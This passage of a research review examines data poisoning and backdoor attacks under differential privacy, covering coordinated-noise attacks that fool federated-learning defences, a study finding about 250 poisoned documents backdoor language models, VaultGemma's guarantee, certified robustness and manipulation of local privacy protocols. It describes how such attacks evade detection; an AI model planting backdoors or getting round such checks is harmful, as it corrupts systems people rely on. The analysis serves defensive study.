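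The same geometry may explain why Krum kept 98 percent of the updates from malicious clients that skipped the noise, but only 42 percent of the honest updates. The squared distance between two honest updates includes the noise of both, roughly 2dσ² for d parameters. The squared distance between an honest update and a noiseless malicious one includes only the honest update's noise, roughly dσ². Krum keeps the updates that are closest to the rest, and the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other.

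Flame compares the angles between updates and ignores their length. The noiseless malicious updates pointed in similar directions, while the honest ones were nearly at right angles to all other updates, so Flame detected the malicious group and removed almost all of it. FreqFed also compares angles, after converting the updates to frequencies, but it made the same mistake as Krum. A server that adopts one of these defences for training with local noise cannot assume that the defence will err on the side of caution.

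### Malicious clients that coordinate their noise

Li and colleagues then built an attack, called RING, that avoids the choice between a weak backdoor and a conspicuous one. Each malicious client's noise looks right on its own but depends on the other malicious clients' noise, so it weakens their combined contribution much less than independent noise would.

The coordinated attack had an average success rate of 90.3 percent across four datasets and six defences, compared with 57.5 percent when malicious clients added ordinary noise and 51.9 percent when they added none. Its results were also more consistent, with a spread of 13.8 percentage points, compared with 39.3 with ordinary noise and 46.6 without noise. On MNIST at ε = 1, its success rate was at least 98.9 percent against every defence. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was no lower than under the simpler attacks, so a routine accuracy test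 would not have revealed the coordinated attack.

However, the average includes some poor models. The experiments on the two photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, used ε = 20, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is a relatively weak privacy regime. With no defence, the CIFAR-10 model under the coordinated attack was only about 27 percent accurate on ten classes. On Sentiment-140, where the model labels tweets as positive or negative, accuracy was around 60 percent, and guessing would give 50. The simpler attacks also succeeded on this dataset against most defences, so it is hard to judge from these results how much coordination helps. The MNIST results are the strongest evidence because the models worked well and the attacks produced clearly different results.

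Coordinated noise may be detectable from the relationship between updates, even when each update has a plausible distribution. The theory of hidden bias does not rule this out. The privacy limit on detectors applies to an attacker who changes a record and leaves the noise mechanism alone, but here the attackers have replaced the noise. Li and colleagues make the same point, and some of their results depend on it.

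### When the defences recover

The masking effect depends on the amount of noise. The next table shows the shares of malicious and honest updates that three of the defences kept on MNIST as the privacy budget grew.

| Malicious clients | Defence | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | Krum | 41 / 56 | 36 / 57 | 23 / 60 |
| Ordinary noise | Flame | 41 / 56 | 37 / 59 | 10 / 76 |
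| Ordinary noise | FreqFed | 42 / 56 | 7 / 69 | 6 / 77 |
| Coordinated noise | Krum | 98 / 42 | 97 / 42 | 8 / 64 |
| Coordinated noise | Flame | 94 / 43 | 92 / 44 | 9 / 75 |
| Coordinated noise | FreqFed | 89 / 45 | 85 / 46 | 9 / 79 |

At ε = 10, all three defences identified most of the coordinated updates, and attack success fell to between 11 and 14 percent. The other three still failed, with attack success above 99 percent. On the tweets, no defence recovered at any ε up to 10. A smaller clipping bound, which reduces the noise without changing ε, helped the same three defences on MNIST, but it also discarded more of what honest clients had learned. Accuracy with Krum fell from 92 percent to 60 percent.

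Malicious clients that add ordinary noise do not always escape detection either. FreqFed caught most of them at ε = 5, and attack success was 12 percent. When all clients held similar data, FreqFed and Flame each kept only 2 percent of the malicious updates at the same ε. Similar data probably helped by leaving the attacker less natural variation to hide in.

The number of colluders also affects whether defences work. With only two in a round, their noise is dependent enough for some defences to detect. On MNIST, MESAS kept 5 percent of the colluders' updates and 97 percent of the honest ones, and attack success was 4 percent, but accuracy fell to 53 percent. Flame detected two colluders on the tweets. With four, both defences failed, and attack success was above 93 percent in each case.

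In most runs the server selected clients in a fixed order, which guaranteed that enough colluders took part in every round. Li and colleagues also tried random selection, with three of the defences and with none. With 20 percent of all clients malicious, attack success stayed above 97 percent. With 10 percent malicious it ranged from 81 to 98 percent, and with 5 percent from 21 to 85 percent. At 5 percent, two or more colluders took part together in only half of the rounds. Coordinated noise also cannot make a weak backdoor effective. A backdoor that divides its trigger among several clients reached only 33 percent attack success on MNIST with no defence.

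### Countermeasures and what they cost

Krum, Flame and FreqFed often kept more of the coordinated updates than of the honest ones. These defences detected a real difference between the two groups but misidentified which was malicious. A server could not simply reverse their decisions, because the pattern disappeared when the data were distributed differently. Flame, for example, kept more of the malicious clients' updates than of the honest clients' under one division of the tweets, but detected the malicious clients under another.

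Each colluder still leaves a trace because its noise is slightly weaker than the protocol requires. This gap may be easier to detect than Li and colleagues suggest when they call it subtle. In a million dimensions, the squared length of pure noise varies by only about 0.14 percent from one draw to the next. A server that knows σ could notice a 1 percent shortfall in the variance, provided it could predict how much the honest part of an update adds to the length. None of the six defences, as the paper describes them, makes this comparison. Attackers who expected such a check would presumably adapt to it.

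Li and colleagues discussed or tested three other countermeasures. The first is to discard updates at random, which removes some of the colluders' contributions from the total. They predict that if the server keeps a fraction f of the malicious updates, the remaining noise has less than 1 − f times the variance of independent noise, so keeping half of them leaves less than half the variance. In the experiment, discarding updates reduced attack success only slightly and reduced accuracy more noticeably.

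The second defence is a deadline for clients' replies. An honest client would need an estimated 5.9 seconds to train and reply, while a colluder would need about 6.7 because coordination takes time. A cut-off near 6 seconds could separate them, but only if every client had the same hardware and network connection. With real phones, the server would exclude people with slow devices, and the model would increasingly reflect the data of those with fast ones.

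The third is for the server to add its own noise after combining the updates. With enough noise, attack success fell from 99.91 percent to 42.45 percent, but accuracy fell from 88.24 percent to 11.18 percent, about the same as guessing. Honest clients are affected by both layers of noise, while the coordinated clients largely avoid the first.

Secure aggregation would not help, since it hides the individual updates that all six defences inspect. Li and colleagues expect the attack to work equally well with secure aggregation, though they did not test this.

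### Earlier claims

*DeSMP* (Hossain, Islam and colleagues, 2021) hid poisoned updates in privacy noise. It took the optimal bias that Giraldo and colleagues had derived for a single number and applied it to the noise on a model's parameters. The attacker aimed to make the model worse in general. On household electricity data, the attack raised the prediction error from 0.01 to 0.07 at ε = 8 and to more than 0.20 at ε = 4, so stronger privacy (smaller ε) allowed greater damage.

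The experiments did not include a detector. The paper argues that the attack is stealthy because it keeps the KL divergence of the noise below a limit γ, but the limit applies to each parameter separately. Divergence adds up over independent parameters, so with γ = 0.01 and 100,000 parameters the total is 1,000. The attack also shifts every parameter the same way, by 0.14σ. If honest updates average close to zero, a server could detect the attack by averaging the parameters of an update, because the average would be shifted by about 45 standard deviations.

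In *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning*, Hossain, Badsha and colleagues (2025) moved the attack to local noise, varied its strength during training, and tested it against three detectors. One detector checks how far an update lies from the average of the others, one checks its prediction error, and the third combines both checks. Using the same kind of electricity data and a small network, they found the detectors 6.8, 12.6 and 13.8 percentage points less accurate against this attack than against clients that sent random updates. Hossain, Badsha and colleagues (2022) had already reported the same three figures in *Adversarial Analysis of the Differentially-Private Federated Learning in Cyber-Physical Critical Infrastructures*.

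These results show that a careful attack is harder to detect than a crude one. To show that the privacy noise is the reason, the experiments would need to compare the same attack with and without noise. Accuracy is also an unhelpful measure here. The combined detector scored 80.8 percent when 10 percent of clients were malicious. If the score is the share of updates classified correctly, a detector that accepted every update would have scored 90 percent. Separate retention rates for malicious and honest clients would have shown how often the detectors missed malicious updates and how often they rejected honest ones.

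The defence proposed in the 2025 article uses a learning algorithm to choose ε by weighing privacy, the model's error without an attack, and its error under attack. The algorithm settled on values near 1.0 and 1.3. This limits how much tampering the noise can hide, but it makes the participants' privacy depend on how the designer weights the three goals.

### A study that found detection unharmed

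Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Can Differential Privacy Hinder Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The team, from Nokia, the Technical University of Munich and Amrita University in India, simulated ten clients, up to three of them malicious. They used MNIST and two network traffic datasets containing cyberattacks, and split the data randomly so that all clients held similar samples. The malicious clients acted independently, either training on false labels or reversing the signs of their model's parameters.

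After each round, the server runs the main detector, which tests the combined model on a secret dataset and raises an alarm if the error rate rises by more than a set amount. In a variant for servers without such a dataset, the clients test the model and report the results. In the paper's example, this variant raised the alarm one round later than the main detector, after the server had sent the poisoned model to the clients.

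The experiments generally used strong noise, with a stated ε of 0.1. Over 100 training runs, the detection rate was 100 percent on the first traffic dataset, 94 to 100 percent on the second, and 95 to 99 percent on MNIST. Between 97 and 98 percent of the alarms were genuine on the first traffic dataset and MNIST, but only 83 to 84 percent were on the second, where about one alarm in six was false.

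Identifying which clients are malicious is harder. The server measures how far each client's update lies from the average, divides the clients into two groups by distance, and treats the smaller group as malicious. Aggarwal and colleagues measured the accuracy of this method over 100 runs with minimal noise, so those results do not show how well it works under strong privacy. When only 5 percent of a malicious client's data were false, the method could barely identify that client. Its success also depended on which parameters the server compared. In the networks used to detect cyberattacks, comparing the last layer of the encoder (the part that compresses the input) exposed the malicious clients, but comparing an earlier layer did not.

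The paper's own measurements also show that noise makes detection harder. As ε fell from 10 to 0.1, the gap in error rates between poisoned and normal rounds shrank by 33 percent on one traffic dataset and 41 percent on the other. The gap in distance between malicious and honest clients shrank by 48 and 81 percent. The paper's conclusion that noise does not significantly hinder detection is therefore better read as a claim that enough of a gap remained to detect these attacks. Nokia's patents on the three algorithms are no reason to reject the results, but they do make independent tests more valuable.

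*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Malicious Clients and Honest-but-Curious Servers* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the conflict between privacy noise and outlier detection with DPAD, a detector designed for noisy updates. DPAD represents updates as points in two dimensions and looks for a dense cluster, on the reasoning that noise moves every point but changes the local density only slightly. A point belongs to the cluster if it has enough neighbours around it or if a chain of such neighbours connects it to the rest. The server discards the points outside. Le, Zhang and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of an unattacked model. The method assumes that malicious updates differ from the majority, and coordinated noise is meant to make that assumption fail. Li and colleagues did not include DPAD among their six defences, so its performance against their attack is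 unknown.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the attackers' goals. False labels and reversed signs damage the whole model. In the Nokia study, MNIST accuracy fell from 91.8 percent to 85.5 with false labels and to 69.8 with reversed signs, drops that a server with good test data could easily detect. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. In the experiments at ε = 1 with no defence, Li and colleagues recorded 84 percent accuracy under the coordinated attack, slightly more than under either simpler attack, so a check based on ordinary test errors would probably have missed it. Aggarwal and colleagues leave backdoors, and clients with dissimilar data, to future work.

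The attackers also differed in how they treated the noise. The Nokia study's malicious clients added it as the protocol required and did not cooperate. The most similar attackers in the other study also added noise, and some defences caught them when the noise was moderate or the clients held similar data. The strongest evidence that noise can mask an attack comes from experiments in which several malicious clients controlled their own noise and worked together.

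Noise levels are hard to compare by ε alone, because ε can cover a single release or a whole training run. Aggarwal and colleagues describe setting the noise for a single release, where ε = 0.1 requires a standard deviation about 48 times the sensitivity. Li and colleagues account for all 125 steps of training, and for ε = 1 over the whole run they use a standard deviation 45 times the sensitivity. The noise multipliers are therefore almost the same, although the values of ε differ tenfold.

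Even so, the noise seems to have been weaker in practice in the Nokia study, where it reduced MNIST accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Li and colleagues' models were roughly 80 percent accurate at ε = 1 and 90 percent or more at ε = 10. The noise in the Nokia study may have been weaker because Aggarwal and colleagues clip each parameter separately, so an update with M parameters can be √M times as long as the limit on each one. If they scaled the noise to the limit for one parameter, the true ε would be far larger than 0.1.

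Aggarwal and colleagues argue that noise matters less as the model grows. They divide the distance between an update and the average by the number of parameters, M, and show that the noise's contribution to this figure shrinks as M increases. But dividing by M also shrinks the attacker's contribution, so the result does not show that the attack becomes easier to detect. They also trained four networks with between 13,600 and 1.38 million parameters and found that the larger ones were more accurate under noise and false labels, but this experiment did not test detection.

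A larger model can make sign reversal easier to detect but a backdoor harder, because the two attacks can spread differently over the parameters. Suppose a crude attack on the whole model, such as sign reversal, changes every parameter by 0.1σ. With 10,000 parameters the change is 10σ long, and a length test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would catch it about 17 percent of the time. With a million parameters the change is 100σ long, and the same test would almost always catch it. A backdoor may instead need a change of fixed length, whatever the model's size. If that length is 30σ, the test would almost always catch the change among 10,000 parameters but only about 16 percent of the time among a million.

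## Does the same noise limit the damage an attacker can do?

When Li and colleagues' malicious clients added the privacy noise, they became harder to detect, but their backdoor also worked less often. Differential privacy should weaken attacks somewhat, because by definition one record can barely change the probability of any output, including the one an attacker wants. Real attackers usually control more than one record, so the usefulness of this protection depends on how fast it weakens as that number grows.

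### From one record to many

Let D₀ be the clean dataset and Dₖ the dataset after an attacker has added or removed k records. Between them lies a chain of datasets D₁, D₂ and so on, each of which differs from the one before by a single record. Let S be the set of outcomes the attacker wants, such as every model that misreads a particular stop sign, and let pᵢ be the probability that training on Dᵢ ends in S. The definition applies to each link of the chain:

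p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ

p₂ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₀ + δ · (1 + e^ε)

After k links,

pₖ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This property is called group privacy. The fraction in the δ term is the sum 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε), because each step multiplies the δ accumulated so far by e^ε and adds another δ. Replacing a record counts as two changes here, one removal and one addition, though some authors define ε so that a replacement counts as one.

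Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this property into a limit on poisoning. Their attacker knows the whole dataset and the training procedure, including the noise distribution, but not the noise values that training will draw. The attacker assigns a cost to every possible model, for example its distance from the model they would like, and tries to make the expected cost J as small as possible. For a cost that is never negative, J equals the area under the curve of Pr[cost > a] as a runs upwards from zero. Differential privacy limits how far each of those probabilities can fall, so it also limits how far the area can shrink. With δ = 0,

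J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean data).

An attacker who wants to divide the expected cost by τ must therefore change at least ln(τ)/ε records. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 records and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24. At ε = 1, the minimums are 1 and 3. When δ is above zero, the limit is even weaker, and changing a finite number of records may reduce the cost to zero.

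The next table gives the factor e^(kε) by which the probability of the attacker's preferred outcome might rise, leaving out the δ term.

| Records changed | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 490 million |
| 50 | 148 | 5 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 100 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |

The bound soon exceeds 1, and it then no longer limits the outcome's probability, which can never be higher than 1. For an outcome that had a 1 percent chance on clean data, this happens once the attacker controls 47 records at ε = 0.1, five at ε = 1 or three at ε = 2.

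This collapse is partly due to the formula rather than the noise. Suppose an attacker profits if the hospital publishes a count of 153 or more, which has a 1 percent chance when the true count is 130 and ε = 0.5. If the attacker adds ten fictitious patients, group privacy lets that chance grow by a factor of e^5, or about 148, so it allows any probability. But ten patients only shift the centre of the noisy count from 130 to 140, about one standard deviation, which raises the chance to about 10 percent. The formula overstates the risk because it multiplies the worst-case factors for each patient as if they all occurred at the same outcome, which is impossible with Gaussian noise. With 50 fictitious patients, the actual chance is 99.8 percent, so even an exact formula would show almost no protection.

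Ma and colleagues also built attacks to test how close a real attacker could get to the limit. They used small linear models and older private training methods, which add noise to the training objective or to the finished parameters. In one test, the learner predicted from six measurements whether a patient's spine was abnormal, with 310 patients and ε = 0.1, and the attack pushed it towards classifying a small cluster of abnormal patients as normal. In another, changing 100 of 1,598 wine records at ε = 1 raised the predicted quality of a bad wine. The attacks grew stronger as k and ε increased, as the theory predicts, but stayed well short of the limit. Ma and colleagues give two possible reasons for this gap. The limit is calculated from nothing about the learner except its ε, and their attacks may not have been the best available. Only the first reason would mean that the learners are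 safer than the limit suggests.

### 250 documents and a private language model

Language models train on text that anyone can publish, so an attacker can contribute records without breaking into anything. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, and the backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

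None of those models was trained with differential privacy, but Google's VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters, was. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not whole documents or people. Long documents fill several sequences, and short ones share a sequence. The training mixture can also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately.

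Comparing the two requires converting documents into sequences. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, enough to fill about 410 sequences. They would appear in more if they shared sequences with other text or if the mixture repeated them. For 410 sequences at ε = 2, the group privacy factor is e^820, a number with 357 digits. The δ term alone exceeds 1 at 13 or more sequences, so the bound then places no limit on the probability of any outcome, however unlikely it was on clean data. The 100 documents that failed would also fill far more than 13 sequences. Keeping the factor down to 10 for 410 sequences would require an ε of about 0.0056.

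As with the hospital, the formula gives up too early, but here a better one would not save the guarantee. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch, on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, so each sequence took part about four times. In the worst case, all 410 sequences push the model in the same direction at the full clipped length C every time, for a total of about 1,670C. The noise in that direction, added up over all the steps, has a standard deviation of about 194C. The push is nearly nine times as large. For a single sequence it would be a fiftieth of the noise, and for 13 sequences about a quarter. (This treats every step as counting equally.)

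These calculations show that the published guarantee does not rule out a backdoor from 250 documents, not that 250 documents would install one in VaultGemma. Poisoned text rarely pushes in a single direction at full strength, and clipping and noise might well raise the number an attacker needs. But according to Google's announcement of the model, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one training sequence but can generally supply one that appears in many. A trigger that appears in 250 documents is like the second kind of fact, which suggests that the model might still learn it. The team also tested whether the model could complete passages from its training data, using about a million samples, and detected no memorisation. That test provides evidence about single passages, but little about a pattern that many documents share.

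A smaller ε would reduce the model's performance further. VaultGemma already performs only about as well as non-private models from five years earlier, and on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11 percent where a non-private Gemma model of the same size scored 40. Changing the protected unit may be more promising. Sinha and McKenna note that protecting users would be better where it is clear which data belong to whom. All the documents from one user would then count as one record, and an attacker with a single account would face the one-record limit however much they wrote. However, web text can rarely be grouped by user, and an attacker who can open 250 accounts would still control 250 records.

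### Certificates for single predictions

Group privacy covers every outcome at once, which is more than a defender usually needs. A robustness certificate guarantees only that no poisoning of a stated size can change the model's prediction for one input. To obtain one, the defender trains many models on the same data, each with fresh noise, and takes the most common label. Suppose 90 percent of them label a photograph "cat" and 5 percent label it "dog". Differential privacy limits how far poisoning R records can lower the first share and raise the second. If "cat" would still be the most common label in the worst case, the prediction is certified for R records. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the prediction is both correct and certified for R records.

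Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, sharpened these certificates for DP-SGD in May. A single pair (ε, δ) describes a mechanism crudely, so they use its whole privacy profile, the function δ(ε) that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. They also work out the profile for R changed records directly, without chaining one-record guarantees. If the winning answer has a share of at least p₁ and the runner-up at most p₂, the prediction cannot change as long as

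max e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ(ε)) + max e^(−ε) · (1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1,

where each maximum runs over all values of ε. The first term is the lowest share to which poisoning can reduce the winner. The second is the lowest combined share of all answers except the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner must still be ahead.

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a noise multiplier of 3 and an image network pretrained on public photographs. According to the paper, the noise at these settings behaves almost like a single Gaussian, which makes it easy to calculate how many changed images the certificates cover. After eight passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the certificate for a vote of 90 percent to 5 percent covers about 30 added or removed images, and the certificate for a vote of 99 percent to 1 percent covers just under 50. Ordinary group privacy, applied to the single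 (ε, δ) pair for the same training run (ε of about 0.15 at δ = 0.00001), would cover only about 12 for the first vote. The sharper analysis more than doubles the protection for that vote, but it still covers changes to less than 0.1 percent of the training data.

Saxena and colleagues also found an error in an earlier certificate by Liu and colleagues (2023). Its proof assumed that r changed examples could together move the sum of gradients no further than one example can. They can move it r times as far, so the earlier certificate overstated the guaranteed protection.

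A backdoor attacker changes the training data and also adds the trigger to the test input. To cover both, Saxena and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the test image too and combine the two guarantees. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, October 2026) covers a wider range of attackers. An f-divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and KL divergence and the measure behind (ε, δ) are both examples. The method adds noise to the data rather than the gradients. Each model trains on a small random sample of the dataset, with noise on the images and sometimes on the labels, and the test image receives noise as well. The defender then calculates a divergence for each component separately and combines them, so a new kind of attacker does not require a new proof.

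On a version of MNIST with only the digits 1 and 7, Rose and Oprea certified over 45 percent of test images against a backdoor attacker who could alter 2 percent of the training set, or roughly 260 images. An earlier method called RAB, which adds noise to the full dataset without sampling, had no useful certified accuracy beyond 0.5 percent. Rose and Oprea attribute the difference to their method's sampling, because a small sample contains few poisoned images. When the attacker could also change labels, the certificates on the two-digit dataset covered changes to up to 3.5 percent of the training images. Label noise did not help on the dataset with all ten digits.

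The attacker in the backdoor result could move each image by a distance of at most 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn one pixel from black to white. Adding a white four-by-four-pixel square to a black background, a common trigger size in experiments, moves the image by a distance of 4. The advantage of adding noise to the images fades well before that. In Rose and Oprea's tests on MNIST without a trigger, it had almost disappeared by a distance of 2, and sampling alone did nearly as well.

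Both kinds of certificate apply to the vote, not to any single model. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, whereas training VaultGemma just once took 2,048 chips. Voting can also weaken the privacy the noise provides. If an organisation published 1,000 models trained with Saxena and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, ε would rise from about 0.15 for one model to about 7 for all of them combined.

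### Clipping or noise?

The theoretical guarantees are weak beyond a few dozen poisoned records, yet in several experiments private training stopped much larger attacks. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun and colleagues reported that limiting the length of clients' updates and adding a little noise weakened backdoors without hurting overall accuracy. Du, Jia and Song (2019) found that noise could even help detection, because a privately trained model does not fit rare examples closely and poisoned examples stand out by their high error. Naseri and colleagues (2022) found that both local and central noise reduced backdoor success in federated learning, with varying losses in accuracy. Xie and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to federated learning, deriving limits on an attacker's expected gain like those of Ma and colleagues.

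Private training clips each example's push on the model and then adds noise, and these two steps work against an attacker in different ways. Suppose a batch contains 99 honest examples that each push some parameter down by 0.1, and one poisoned example that pushes it up by 50. Without clipping, the poisoned example outweighs the honest ones by 50 to 9.9. If clipping cuts its push to 1, the honest examples outweigh it by 9.9 to 1, even without noise. The noise averages zero, so it doesn't change the attacker's average push. It helps by masking pushes that are small compared with it, including those of honest but unusual examples.

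Even without noise, clipping can sharply limit the effect of poisoned data. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) used poisoning to measure ε. If poisoned data visibly change a model, the true ε cannot be small. Training with clipping but no noise has no formal privacy guarantee, so its ε is infinite. Yet on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, a standard backdoor changed the model so little that the measurement could prove only that ε was at least 0.11. The paper then designed poisoned examples to withstand clipping, and an attacker who knows about the defence can do the same.

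*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong et al., 2020) tested DP-SGD as a defence against attacks that use a single poisoned example. On a dataset of shopping records, DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 0.01 reduced the attacker's success rate to about 9 percent. Noise that weak gives practically no privacy, so clipping probably accounted for most of the reduction. On Fashion-MNIST, the success rate fell to zero with tighter clipping and a multiplier of 0.8, but that result does not separate the effect of clipping from that of noise. *Witches' Brew* (2020) nevertheless cites this study to support the view that noise is the key factor. Its own test varied only the noise and kept the clipping fixed, and it clipped whole batches, whereas DP-SGD clips each example. The paper also points out that an attacker who knows the noise level can allow for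 it when preparing the poisoned data.

The clearest evidence that clipping can miss poisoned examples with small gradients comes from *HaS-Nets* (2020). With weak noise on Fashion-MNIST, an ordinary backdoor succeeded 10 to 20 percent of the time. A version whose poisoned examples produced smaller gradients, many of which probably fell below the clipping bound, succeeded 63 percent of the time. Much stronger noise stopped the attack when 1 percent of the training data were poisoned, but at 3 percent it succeeded 85.9 percent of the time. This is the pattern one would expect from group privacy, although both poisoning rates involve far more records than the theory's guarantees cover.

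Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) ran a later and broader test in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*. They added a trigger to half the images of one class, about 2,500 images in CIFAR-10, and changed their labels. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded 98 percent of the time. Stronger noise in DP-SGD lowered both the attack's success and the model's accuracy, but how much accuracy the model lost for a given reduction in attack success depended on the optimiser. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and it plays no role in the privacy guarantee. With 2,500 poisoned images, group privacy gives no meaningful guarantee at any usable ε, so any protection they observed came from how these models happen to learn and might not hold against a different attack.

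Razmi and colleagues had more success with two other methods. The first, PATE, splits the data among many "teacher" models, whose noisy votes then label the training examples for a final model. Razmi and colleagues attribute its resistance mainly to the splitting, which agrees with Rose and Oprea's findings about sampling. The second, label differential privacy, protects only the labels and needs less noise. It weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen answer. When there were few poisoned images, one such algorithm removed the backdoor's effect with the highest accuracy of all the methods tested. However, label differential privacy gives a weaker privacy guarantee because it does not hide the images. An organisation that wants protection against poisoning might therefore choose different noise from one that wants privacy.

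### The attacker's data must pass through the mechanism

Every limit derived from differential privacy assumes that the attacker's contribution is clipped and noised like everyone else's. In federated learning, this is certain only if the server does both, since a malicious client can skip them. Each malicious client then counts as one record, no matter how many false examples it holds, but the limit weakens as more clients collude. With 24 malicious clients, as in Li and colleagues' simulations, a guarantee of ε = 1 per client would allow them to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^24, or about 26 billion.

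Training data can also bypass the mechanism when nobody is cheating. Many organisations take a model that was trained without differential privacy and apply DP-SGD only when they adapt it to their own data. The *VaultGemma* report warns that this leaves the original training data unprotected. It also leaves the model exposed to poisoning of that data, because any resulting backdoor is in the model before clipping or noise begins. The reported ε therefore limits only what an attacker can do through the adaptation data.

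## Does it matter who adds the noise?

When participants add the noise themselves, a dishonest one can skip it or forge a message outright. The server has to amplify every message to recover a signal from the noise, so a forged message has an unusually large effect on the result.

### One liar's leverage

Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, is the simplest local method. Suppose the hospital asks each of its 1,000 patients whether they have diabetes. Each patient tells the truth with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and otherwise gives the opposite answer. A "yes" is then e^ε times as likely from a patient with diabetes as from one without, the largest ratio that ε-differential privacy allows.

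The raw number of "yes" answers would be far too high, since many healthy patients give one. At ε = 0.5 it would be about 409, although only 130 patients have diabetes. The server corrects for this by counting each "yes" as e^ε/(e^ε − 1) and each "no" as −1/(e^ε − 1). On average, a diabetic then adds 1 to the estimate and a healthy patient adds 0. But a patient who ignores the random step and switches a "no" to a "yes" moves the estimate by the difference between the two values,

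(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

| ε | Chance of a truthful answer | Value of a "yes" | Value of a "no" | Effect of switching one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.5 | −9.5 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.6 | −0.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose 50 healthy patients always report "yes". At ε = 0.5 they raise the estimate by about 127, from 130 to 257, and at ε = 0.1 by about 525. If the same 50 lied about their diagnosis but let the software randomise their answers, they would raise it by only 50 on average. Under central noise, they could also add at most 50, whatever ε is.

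### Why a better local protocol does not help

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proves that every local protocol has this weakness if each user sends the server a single message. Suppose a million people use randomised response at ε = 0.1. The true answer is "yes" for half of them, and 1 percent are liars who always report "yes". About 50.5 percent of the reports will be "yes". An honest population in which the true answer is "yes" for 60 percent would produce the same share. The server cannot tell these populations apart, so its estimate must be wrong by at least 5 percentage points for one of them.

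The argument extends to other protocols because randomised response is the most informative local method for yes-or-no data. Any other method with the same ε is equivalent to randomised response followed by processing that doesn't use the true answer. Attackers can apply the same processing to their false answers, so an attack on randomised response also works against those methods.

When ε is small, m liars among n users can shift the estimated average by roughly m/(εn), while m people who lie only about their data can shift it by m/n. The honest users' noise produces an error of roughly 1/(ε√n). The liars can therefore cause more error than the noise once there are more than about √n of them, which is 1,000 in a million. Reducing ε increases both errors by about the same factor, so it does not change this threshold much.

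Questions with many possible answers are more vulnerable. If a keyboard app estimates how often people type each of d words, attackers can distort the estimated frequencies by about √d/ε times as much as they could by lying about their own words. Cheu and colleagues define the breakdown point as the share of dishonest users that makes the results worthless, and for this task it is roughly ε/√d. For 10,000 words, ignoring constants, that is 1 percent of users at ε = 1 and 0.1 percent at ε = 0.1.

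Some protocols are much worse than this minimum. In the simplest extension of randomised response, each user sends a noisy yes or no for every word. With d words, this allows distortions about √d times larger than necessary (100 times for 10,000 words). The most resistant protocols use public random numbers to compress each report to a single bit, which leaves a dishonest user little to choose. They can be just as accurate as the others when everyone is honest, so an accuracy test alone would not show which protocols resist tampering better.

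### Making an unpopular answer look popular

Cheu and colleagues considered attackers who want to make the results useless. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, studied attackers who want to promote particular answers, such as a phishing page in a survey of browser home pages. They assume that the attacker can register fake users, and they cite prices of 0.4 to 3 cents for a Hotmail account. At those prices, enough accounts to make up 5 percent of a survey with a million genuine users would cost between about $210 and $1,600.

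Their analysis covers three protocols. In generalised randomised response, each user reports one item, which is occasionally the true one and otherwise random. With 1,024 items and ε = 1, users report their true item only 0.27 percent of the time, so the server multiplies the signal by about 600. If 5 percent of users are fake and all report the same item, that item's estimated share rises by about 2,980 percentage points. A share above 100 percent is impossible, so the attack would succeed only if nobody checked the output.

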